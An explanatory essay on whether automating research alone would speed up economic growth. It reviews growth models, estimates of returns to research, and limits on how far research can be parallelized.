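# Would automating research alone speed up economic growth? Parallel research and the inputs it needs

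## What the question asks and the growth theory behind it

Economists attribute much of the long-run rise in living standards to new technology, and people have so far done most of the research that produces it. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over that research while people kept doing the rest of the economy's work. Economists disagree about whether growth would then speed up a lot or only a little. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the relevant models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In a September 2025 revision, they concluded that the answer depends largely on whether automated research "proves highly parallelizable" and whether it requires inputs "that scale with economic activity rather than with effective computation".

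Research is parallelizable if many researchers can split it into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A million automated researchers will get much further than a thousand only if there is enough separate work for them and most of that work does not have to wait for someone else's result.

The condition about inputs concerns what research needs besides thinking. Better chips and software make it cheaper to run more AI researchers, even if the economy stays the same size. But experience from making and using products accumulates roughly in proportion to economic output. If research requires such experience, a large population of automated researchers may run short of it long before they run short of computing power.

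Trammell and Korinek allow one exception: automated researchers might invent ways to automate production, and growth would then rise. Their view is also more guarded than in the October 2023 version of their paper, whose abstract described automated research simply as "speeding growth further".

### Rival inputs and nonrival ideas

Both conditions come from the distinction between rival and nonrival goods, which the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a machine or an hour of a worker's time. A design is nonrival because any number of factories can use it at once.

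Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, illustrated the difference with a maker of computer disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Suppose 20,000 hours of design work would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. With twice the design work, two factories and 200 workers, the firm would then produce three times as much storage a year.

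Let X stand for all the rival inputs and A for the level of technology. Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), which economists call constant returns to scale. Doubling the technology as well more than doubles output, which is why growth in ideas can raise income per person. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once, as Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*.

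Nonrivalry also limits the gains from doubling research. A second identical factory is worth as much as the first, but a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing because everyone could already use the first. Trammell (2026) therefore argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling inputs is guaranteed to double output for factories but not for laboratories. Two research teams could do the same work, but most of the repeated work would be worthless, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only to the extent that they find different things to do.

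### The production function and the research equation

A production function relates the inputs of an economy to its output. For an economy that still needs human workers, a simple version is

Y ∝ A × L

where Y is output, L is the number of workers and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment, does not appear because it grows along with output. If technology doubles and the workforce stays the same, output eventually doubles too, once the economy has built the capital to go with it.

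A second equation describes where technology comes from. Write g for the growth rate of technology, N for research input (the amount of research effort at work at one time, by people or machines) and λ and β for two constants. Then

g ∝ N^λ × A^(−β)

Jones uses this equation, with different letters for some of the quantities, and Trammell and Korinek start from it when they analyze automated research.

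The constant λ, called the duplication exponent, is the percentage rise in the pace of progress when research input rises by 1%. Suppose 100 research teams raise technology by 2% a year. If λ is 1, 200 teams raise it by 4% a year. If λ is one half, 200 teams raise it by about 2.8%, and it takes 400 to reach 4%. A value below 1 is consistent with researchers partly repeating each other's work. A value above 1 is possible in principle, if researchers help one another enough.

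The constant β, called the difficulty exponent, measures how fast progress gets harder as technology advances. Suppose β is 1 and the same 100 teams keep working until technology has doubled. Their rate of progress will have fallen from 2% a year to 1%. If β were 0, it would stay at 2% forever. Growth theorists call a model with β above 0 semi-endogenous. In such a model, research drives growth, but the growth rate can stay constant only if the research effort keeps growing.

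If both examples hold, so that λ is one half and β is 1, society needs four times as many research teams to restore the old growth rate after technology doubles. Four times the research input therefore supports twice the technology in the long run. The return ratio, λ/β, is the long-run percentage gain in technology per 1% more research input, and here it is one half. Research input growing by 4% a year would therefore sustain technology growth of 2% a year. Estimates of the ratio differ widely between fields of research.

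Older papers often write the equation with φ, which equals 1 − β. The two versions are equivalent, but they suggest different meanings of "harder" because the φ version tracks the absolute size of each year's improvement. If β is one half, for example, φ is also one half, and a fixed group of researchers makes larger absolute improvements as technology advances, but each improvement is a smaller percentage of the total. Ideas can therefore get harder to find in the sense that matters for growth rates even while past discoveries help researchers.

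In the research equation, N^λ has no upper limit even when λ is well below 1, so the equation assumes that enough researchers could in principle achieve any rate of progress with the tools they already have. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible and proposes that existing tools limit how much research effort can be productive at once.

### Complements, substitutes and effective computation

Whether abundant machines can make up for a shortage of something else depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers shift their mix of two inputs towards one of them when its relative price falls by 1%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), an earlier guide for non-economists, gives left and right shoes as the extreme case. However cheap left shoes become, nobody buys more of them than of right shoes, so the elasticity is zero.

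Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits the result. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are gross substitutes, and the plentiful one can take over. A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let K be the amount of capital and, leaving technology aside, let

Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

In the results below, labour stays at 1 unit while capital increases. The two columns use elasticities of one half and 2.

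| Units of capital | Output if elasticity is ½ | Output if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 121 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 10,201 |

If capital and labour are gross complements, output never exceeds 1, however many machines the economy builds. If they are gross substitutes, output keeps rising and capital eventually accounts for nearly all of it. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is currently no greater than 1. That is why the simple production function above includes workers, and why growth in rich countries has depended on technology that makes each worker more productive.

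The same test applies to the inputs to research. Automated researchers and information from real-world production could be gross complements, in which case a shortage of that information would limit research progress no matter how many automated researchers there were.

Effective computation is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. The research group Epoch AI calls this "effective compute" in *GATE* (2025), its model of AI and the economy. Epoch AI cites studies which found that the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given accuracy halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. At a halving time of 12 months, a data centre with the same chips would have eight times its original effective computation after three years. If the number of chips had also doubled, it would have sixteen times the original amount.

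Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware benefits only the chips that firms buy from then on. Effective computation can therefore grow quickly with little new construction and little growth in the wider economy. *GATE* applies the research equation separately to hardware and software progress, each with its own exponents.

Effective computation is an incomplete measure of what research can achieve, though. Epoch AI notes that it doesn't account for the difference between serial and parallel computing or for the availability of data. These missing factors are similar to the two conditions that Trammell and Korinek single out, so a forecast based only on effective computation could miss both.

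### Three ways to grow

"Faster growth" can mean several things, and the differences between them are enormous.

Exponential growth has a constant rate. A quantity that doubles every period, for example, runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Income per person in the United States has grown roughly exponentially for about 150 years, at around 2% a year, which doubles it roughly every 35 years. A permanent rise to 4% would be a historic change, cutting the doubling time to about 18 years, but growth would still be exponential.

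In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In the series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, for example, the quantity first doubles, then quadruples, then rises sixteenfold. The numbers soon become extremely large, but they remain finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth is faster still. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles in the first year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. It reaches 2 after 1 year, 4 after 1.5 years, 8 after 1.75 years and 16 after 1.875 years. Infinitely many doublings fit within two years, so the formula gives infinity at the two-year mark. This happens because the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, whereas in the double-exponential series it rises in proportion to the quantity's logarithm, which grows much more slowly.

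No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. Trammell and Korinek (2020) treat the hyperbolic case as a benchmark that an economy might resemble for a while, until land, energy or something else limited its growth. "Explosive growth" means any growth whose rate keeps rising, including both double-exponential and hyperbolic growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

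### Which work the machines do

Arguments about AI and growth often go wrong because one side is thinking about automating research and the other about automating production. In these models, automating an activity means making capital a gross substitute for labour in it. People may still do some of the work, but a shortage of people no longer limits how much gets done.

If only research is automated, machines can supply the research input N, but producing goods and services still requires human workers, no matter how many machines there are. Output remains proportional to A × L, so better technology makes each worker more productive. An AI system that designs better algorithms or drugs is an example of automating only research, as long as people still staff the factories and hospitals.

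If only production is automated, machines make the goods, including more machines, while human researchers still do the inventing. Capital replaces labour in the production function, so output becomes roughly proportional to A × K. The standard picture is a robot factory that builds robots to a fixed design. In the summary of their review, Trammell and Korinek describe such machines as able to "self-replicate", and machines that do research as able to "self-improve".

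If both research and production are automated, machines invent things and also build them. This is an unstated assumption in many popular accounts of an AI-driven boom, so those accounts are poor evidence about the effect of automating research alone.

"Research alone" may mean every field of science and engineering, or only the research that improves AI software. Davidson and colleagues, for instance, simulate full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors. A conclusion about AI software may not hold for medicine or materials, where λ, β and the inputs research needs may all differ.

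## What happens to growth if only research is automated

When machines take over research alone, output remains proportional to A × L, but research no longer depends on the supply of human researchers. A society can add human researchers only by raising more people or moving them out of other jobs, but it can build more research machines whenever it has more output to invest. Better technology raises output, and investing that output in more machines improves technology further. Whether this loop permanently speeds up growth depends on how quickly research gets harder.

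### The condition for growth to sustain itself

Trammell and Korinek derive the condition by closing the loop in the standard semi-endogenous model. Capital grows in step with output, so once machines do the research, research input does too. Putting A × L in place of N in the research equation gives

g ∝ (A × L)^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β) × L^λ

If the workforce is constant, only A changes on the right-hand side. Each time technology doubles, the economy can afford twice as many machine researchers, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. Each doubling also makes further progress harder, which divides the pace by 2^β.

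Suppose technology initially grows by 2% a year. If λ is one half and β is 1, growth slows to about 1.4% once technology has doubled and to 1% once it has quadrupled. If λ is 1 and β is one half, growth instead rises to about 2.8% and 4% at the same points. If λ and β are equal, growth stays at 2%.

Without population growth, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the return ratio, λ/β, is at least 1. If the ratio is above 1, the equation gives hyperbolic growth.

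Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the hyperbolic case is harder to reach than equations of this kind suggest. The equations assume instantaneous feedback, but in practice each improved system takes time to build before it can start improving the next one. If each round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a finite date. A ratio above 1 is therefore better evidence of acceleration than of a literal singularity.

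### What population growth adds

When the population grows, technology can grow steadily even if the ratio is below 1. The pace stays constant only if growth in research input exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of technology.

Let n be the growth rate of the population. If people do the research and a constant share of them are researchers, research input grows at n, and technology grows at n × λ/β. If machines do the research, research input grows as fast as total output, at g + n. Solving λ × (g + n) = β × g gives

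g = n × λ/(β − λ)

The table below applies both formulas to a population that grows by 1% a year.

| Return ratio | Long-run growth with human researchers | Long-run growth with automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 3/5 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 9/10 | 0.9% | 9% |

The first two ratios come from research on the whole economy. At a ratio of one third, automating research raises long-run growth from one third to one half of population growth. At three fifths, it raises long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth. The third ratio is hypothetical and illustrates how sensitive the result becomes as the ratio approaches 1.

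In the first two rows, even the higher figure is below the 2% a year typical of rich countries. Past growth came partly from putting a rising share of people and spending into research, and that share can't rise forever. The model therefore predicts that growth will eventually slow if people keep doing the research, and at these ratios automation would offset only part of that slowdown. If the population stopped growing, both formulas would give zero long-run growth.

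### The burst before the long run

Those figures describe where growth settles, which might take decades. Before then, technology could advance very quickly as capital moved into research.

Trammell and Korinek illustrate the possible scale using Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of that stock has been doubling about every ten months. Spending on information processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP, so there is also room to buy more.

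The assumption about efficiency matters a great deal. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson warn that the first AI systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the software improved.

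Still, a temporary burst of growth could leave a society permanently richer. Suppose a society permanently raises the share of its resources going to automated research tenfold. The equations imply that technology would eventually be about 3 times higher than otherwise if the return ratio is one third, and about 32 times higher if it is three fifths. If the threefold gain took 20 years, it would add almost 6 percentage points to annual growth during that time. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same qualitative result in a related model, in which more intensive or more efficient research raises the level of technology and can speed up growth for a while, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

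### Estimates for the whole economy and for semiconductors

Economists usually estimate the return ratio by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research input over a period when both rates were fairly steady. For example, if technology grew by 2% a year while research input grew by 6%, the ratio is one third.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found about the same figure for the US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports a replication of their result with an even lower median of 0.25. On these figures, automating research alone falls far short of making growth sustain itself.

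Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argued in 2024 that such estimates are too low because the average ability of researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. If so, useful research effort has grown more slowly than a headcount suggests, and each unit of it has achieved more. Correcting for this, they put the ratio at about three fifths, still well below 1. Trammell and Korinek consider the higher figure relevant to AI because a laboratory can run many copies of its best model, so it needn't accept less able researchers as it expands.

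Semiconductor efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, growing about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it. At that ratio, automated chip research would easily produce explosive growth if chips were the only input the research needed.

However, the figure of 5 assumes that semiconductor researchers produced all of the improvement. If advances in other industries contributed, the ratio is too high, because it includes progress that semiconductor research didn't cause. Automating chip research alone would then improve chips less than the ratio implies, because the other industries would not speed up with it.

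Spillovers would help again if machines did research in many fields at once. Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the simulation mentioned earlier, where software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated, a singularity follows within six years.

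### Estimates for AI software

Software has a shorter feedback loop that doesn't depend on growth in the wider economy. If AI researchers find a way to run themselves with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research input is then proportional to software efficiency, and the condition for acceleration is again a return ratio above 1.

Forethought explains the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If each further doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each requires only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after 8 months. The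 threshold is twice as many papers, because the number of AI researchers also doubles each time.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time. Epoch AI measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The estimated return ratio was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold, and the true value could be above it.

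Epoch AI also studied four fields with much thinner data. Forethought reports these central estimates alongside the chess result.

| Field | Return ratio | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Computing time needed to play at a given level |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 | Speed of the solving programs |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computing power needed for training |
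| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | Data needed for training |
| Satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | Speed of the solving programs |

Four of the five figures exceed 1, but none of those four is statistically distinguishable from 1. Each is based on a single average rate of progress and uses the number of authors publishing in the field as a proxy for research effort. The image recognition and reinforcement learning figures also measure the cost of training a system, whereas the loop depends on the cost of running one. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess estimate more weight.

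Forethought uses much the same evidence, and its best guess for AI software is 1 to 4. The upper end depends on judgment, because Forethought allows up to a doubling for improvements made after a model's main training and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures don't include.

On the other hand, these estimates may be too high. Researchers used more and more computing power for experiments during the years the estimates cover, and this may have caused some of the progress that the calculations attribute to people. Suppose software efficiency grows by 60% a year and the number of researchers by 40%, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If experiments account for half of research spending and their computing power grows by 100% a year, total research input grows by 70%, using the spending-weighted average from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The ratio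 is then only 0.86.

With hardware fixed, Forethought lowers its guess for the ratio to between 0.5 and 2. Even if the ratio is below the threshold, software could improve very quickly at first. In one of Forethought's examples, the ratio is 0.7 and AI software initially doubles in a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

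A ratio above 1 in software would not change the ratio for the rest of the economy. If that ratio is one third, doubling the amount of general research would still raise technology by only about 26% in the long run. But if the number of AI researchers running on existing chips exploded, general research input could double many times quickly. Trammell and Korinek consider this a possible route to explosive growth, provided that research doesn't run short of other inputs.

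### Whether machines can do enough of the research

These estimates assume that AI can already do every research task. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) instead models AI research while people still do part of it, and asks whether software progress could accelerate with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The answer depends on improvements in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

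AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate, because the tasks are gross complements. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human work limits progress. If AI takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1.

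The efficiency return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli estimates that AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubles only slightly more often than research input does. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whom Tadepalli cites, estimate a higher return of 1.89 for language models.

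Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

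Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability, since the result depends on the choice of ranges and the data are weak. Some growth rates come from different periods, for instance, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, which is a more reliable finding. In this model, AI research is more likely to stall because AI remains too expensive to run than because it can't do enough of the tasks.

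### Why growth data do not reveal λ

All these methods estimate λ/β, and very different pairs of constants can have the same ratio. Suppose λ is 0.2 and β is 0.6 in one economy, while λ is 1 and β is 3 in another. In both, research input growing by 6% a year sustains technology growth of 2%, so decades of steady growth would look identical.

The two economies would react very differently to a sudden tenfold increase in research input. Because λ determines the initial speedup, progress would speed up by a factor of only about 1.6 in the first economy but 10 in the second. The speedup would also fade much sooner in the second. Leaving aside any further feedback, technology in both would end up at about 2.2 times the level it would otherwise have reached, because the ratio determines the eventual gain.

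The same problem affects forecasts of an explosion in AI software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes separate values for λ (1.40) and β (1.01) from Whitfill. If software efficiency initially doubles in 4.5 months, these values imply that its growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months. Halving both values leaves their ratio unchanged but increases this time to about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. Tadepalli, like many others, assumes that λ is at most 1.

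Estimating the two constants separately requires frequent measurements of how progress responded when research input changed abruptly. Economy-wide growth has been too steady for that. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues' result is compatible with the constants being both very large or both very small. If λ is close to zero, even an enormous number of automated researchers would barely speed up progress, and the burst described above would be slow.

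### When innovation undercuts its own profits

A separate objection is that firms would not pay for all this research. A firm that develops a better product recovers its costs from the profits it makes until a rival overtakes it. If automated research made better products arrive ten times as often, each would have about a tenth of the time to earn back the cost of developing it. Firms would cut their research spending until innovation was slow enough to be profitable again.

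Economists call this process creative destruction, and it can limit growth even when research capacity is abundant. Many models of it already treat capital as the only input to research, as Trammell and Korinek observe, and they still don't predict explosive growth. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automation can even reduce growth, because innovation takes two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. That shortens the monopoly a firm can earn by succeeding at the other stage, so firms invest less in that stage.

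*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) combines this mechanism with the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. In the model, firms improve a product until they run out of ideas for it, and then newcomers replace it with a new kind of product that has more room for improvement, as digital cameras replaced film. The long-run growth rate is constant. A 10% subsidy for improving existing products raises that rate by half a percentage point, but a subsidy for inventing new kinds of product lowers it, because additional competitors reduce the profits from improving products.

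In their equations, long-run growth depends on the cost of inventing new products relative to the cost of improving old ones. If AI made both cheaper in the same proportion, long-run growth would not change. This result does not depend on the return ratio, so even a ratio above 1 would not guarantee faster growth.

The objection is weaker where research doesn't have to pay for itself through a temporary monopoly. A government could fund automated research directly, for example, or subsidise improvements enough to make up for the shorter period of profit.

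It is also unclear how well these models describe actual growth. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, finds that almost all models in the wider family they belong to have the strange implication that a society could have grown enormously faster at any time by concentrating its research on a few products, and that a single country or large company could have done so on its own. If that were true, automated researchers who coordinated well could achieve extremely fast growth even without being cleverer or more numerous than past human researchers. Trammell thinks there is more likely a limit to how fast anyone can improve a given product, however many researchers work on it at once.

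## What it means for research to be parallelizable

A limit on how fast anyone can improve something makes little difference while the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but it could matter a great deal once machines do the research, because the number of researchers could then jump. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how large the jump could be at a single company. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write). In tests on AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times lower or higher, but the leading AI companies employ only thousands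 of researchers.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers will cost about as much to run as today's models, but the first ones may cost far more. Still, research input in AI could plausibly rise a thousandfold. The resulting speedup in progress would depend on how much of the extra work can usefully be done at the same time.

### Duplication, serial depth and coordination

When researchers work at the same time, their work often overlaps. Some of the overlap is waste, as when two teams write the same paper, but some of it protects against any one approach failing. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which discusses when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, counts this robustness as an advantage of having several approaches to try at once. Suppose each approach to a problem has an independent 10% chance of working. Ten teams trying different approaches have a 65% chance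 of solving it, twenty have an 88% chance and fifty have more than 99%. The last thirty teams add only about 12 percentage points, because the first twenty would usually have solved the problem without them.

Serial depth is the number of research steps that must be done one after another. Suppose a project needs 1,000 experiments that each take a week. If no experiment depends on another, 1,000 teams can finish the project in a week. But if the experiments come in 20 rounds of 50, and nobody can plan a round before seeing the results of the previous one, 1,000 teams will take 20 weeks. Fifty teams would finish just as quickly, because only 50 experiments can run at a time.

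AI research has serial depth even though nearly all of it happens on computers. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and many of the computations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but Trammell argues that only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. If training each new generation of models could start only after the previous generation's three-month run had finished, laboratories could produce at most four generations a year, however many researchers they had. They can avoid some of this waiting by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding methods that need less training, though nobody knows how much.

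One way to measure serial depth is to check whether a series of past improvements depended on each other. If each would have worked without the others, researchers could have found them all at once, but if the later ones helped only because the earlier ones were in place, researchers probably had to find them in order. Trammell's paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026) suggests doing this for the public record of improvements to NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible.

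Researchers working in parallel also have to coordinate, which takes effort that could have gone into research. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread themselves across the promising directions and fit their work together. If 1,000 researchers each write a one-page report every day, anyone who wants to keep up has to read 999 pages a day. Teams can cut the reading by dividing into groups that share only summaries, but then they are more likely to repeat work or miss a result they needed. Reducing duplication therefore usually takes more coordination.

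These obstacles limit large teams in different ways. Duplication makes each additional researcher less useful than the last. Coordination can make additional researchers harmful if they take up more of their colleagues' time than they save. Serial depth sets a minimum time for the project, however many researchers work on it.

### Overlap at one time and difficulty over time

The limits on parallel research are separate from the problem of ideas getting harder to find. Ord uses common nicknames for the two effects, the "stepping-on-toes effect" for the one λ represents and the "fishing-out effect" for the one β represents. If a hundred boats fish a lake on the same afternoon, they get in each other's way, which is the first effect. The second is that after years of fishing there are fewer fish left, so even a lone boat catches less.

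To separate the effects of λ and β, suppose one country puts 10,000 researchers on a problem for a year, while another puts 1,000 equally able researchers on it for ten years. Both use 10,000 researcher-years. If λ is 1, they make the same progress. If λ is one half, the first country gets only as far as the second does in about 3.2 years. The value of β doesn't affect this comparison, because both countries face the same difficulties in the same order.

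Historical data rarely allow such a clean comparison. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, repeats a well-known finding by Bloom and colleagues about Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Keeping up that pace takes 18 times as much research input as it did in 1971. This shows that progress got harder as chips improved but, like other data on steady growth, it doesn't reveal λ.

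An experiment can separate the two effects by giving teams of different sizes the same problem and the same amount of time. Trammell proposes doing this with growing populations of AI agents, which are much easier to add and remove than human researchers.

### What a thousand times more researchers would achieve

The standard research equation represents all the obstacles to parallel work with a single constant, λ. If λ is 0.7, then 1,000 times as much research input makes progress about 126 times as fast. If λ is 0.4, progress is about 16 times as fast. Every tenfold increase in research input multiplies the pace by the same factor, so the pace has no upper limit.

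Serial depth suggests a different equation. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. Let s be the fraction of the work that must happen in sequence, and measure research input N relative to today's. Amdahl's law is then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a project takes today's team 100 days, and 10 of those days are strictly serial. A team 1,000 times as large can finish the other 90 days' work in about two hours, but it still needs the 10 days. The project therefore takes just over 10 days, which is about 9.9 times as fast. No team, however large, could speed it up more than tenfold.

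One can also combine a constant λ with a ceiling on how much research effort is usable at once. The last column of the table below sets that ceiling at 100 times today's effort. Each figure is the initial pace of progress relative to today's.

| Research input relative to today | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 | One tenth of the work is serial | λ = 0.7, with a ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
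| 100 | 25 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 16 | 9.9 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,800 | 251 | 10 | 25 |

With ten times as many researchers, the equation with a λ of 0.7 and the one with a serial share of one tenth give almost the same result, but with a million times as many, their results differ by a factor of more than 1,500. Observations of tenfold growth in research teams are therefore not enough to tell which equation is right.

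Extrapolating from small changes is even more misleading. When a tenth of the work is serial, the first 1% of extra researchers speeds up progress by about 0.9%. Treating this as a constant λ of 0.9 would imply that 1,000 times as many researchers would work 500 times as fast, instead of 9.9 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids this problem by letting the responses to research effort and to past progress change over time, so accelerating progress in its model may be only a temporary "growth spurt".

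Amdahl's law is also an imperfect model of research because it assumes a fixed piece of work, whereas a society with more researchers would start more projects. If those projects were independent, total progress could keep rising with the number of researchers even if no single project finished sooner. Serial depth therefore limits a field only to the extent that its projects build on each other's results.

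A similar limit can arise when machines can't yet do every research task. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks in Tadepalli's model. If extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another, unlimited computing power raises research capacity to at most ten times what the people could manage alone, which matches the limit in Amdahl's law. If extra work can partly make up for a shortage, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, the limit is 100 times. Full automation removes this limit but not serial depth, since machines also have to wait for the results of experiments.

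### A factory in ten minutes and every experiment at once

Trammell defends the idea of a ceiling with a thought experiment about a factory that makes robots. The owners want to double its productivity, so that it makes robots twice as quickly or at half the cost. However many of today's engineers work on this with today's tools, they will not manage it in ten minutes. They have to think of improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

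The standard equation implies that a big enough team could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Suppose 100 engineers would need a year. A year contains about 52,600 ten-minute periods, so the team would have to work 52,600 times as fast. If λ is 0.7, it would need to be about 5.5 million times as large, or roughly 550 million engineers. In reality, nearly all of them would spend the ten minutes waiting for the first test to finish.

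This is a good argument that a ceiling exists, but it is little help in estimating how high the ceiling is. With enough engineers, the same factory might double its productivity in a month, and growth that fast would still transform an economy. For a forecast, whether doubling takes a year or a month matters much more than whether it could take ten minutes.

Even in AI research, a laboratory could not escape the problem by using enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Trammell calculates what this would involve for a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Even if each parameter could be only 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a cube with sides more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometres long, and light would take far longer than the age of the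 universe to cross it.

In practice, researchers try the ideas that look most promising and ignore nearly all the others. The calculation shows that brute force can't replace judgement, but it doesn't show how quickly the returns fall when a laboratory runs 1,000 promising experiments instead of 100. The stronger objection to running experiments in parallel is that researchers often learn from earlier results which experiments are promising, and a laboratory that runs them all at once loses that guidance.

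*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses the standard equation for its forecast but notes that the equation may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour. Researchers have checked such models against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

### A ceiling that rises with technology

A permanently fixed limit on how much research can be done in parallel is as implausible as no limit. Better robots might make rebuilding the robot factory much faster, and an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls anything that helps researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work "parallelization technology". One existing example is the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents, which lets a single project make productive use of more computing power.

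In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell adds this technology to the standard model. Useful research input is now the smaller of two quantities: the research effort available, N, and the ceiling on how much of it researchers can use at once, which can be called M. The research equation becomes

g ∝ (the smaller of N and M)^λ × A^(−β)

While research effort is below the ceiling, this is the standard equation. Trammell thinks most past research was below the ceiling, because parallelization technology improved quickly enough that the scarcity of researchers usually limited progress more than the ceiling did. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from even a long record of past growth. Automation could take research effort above it for the first time.

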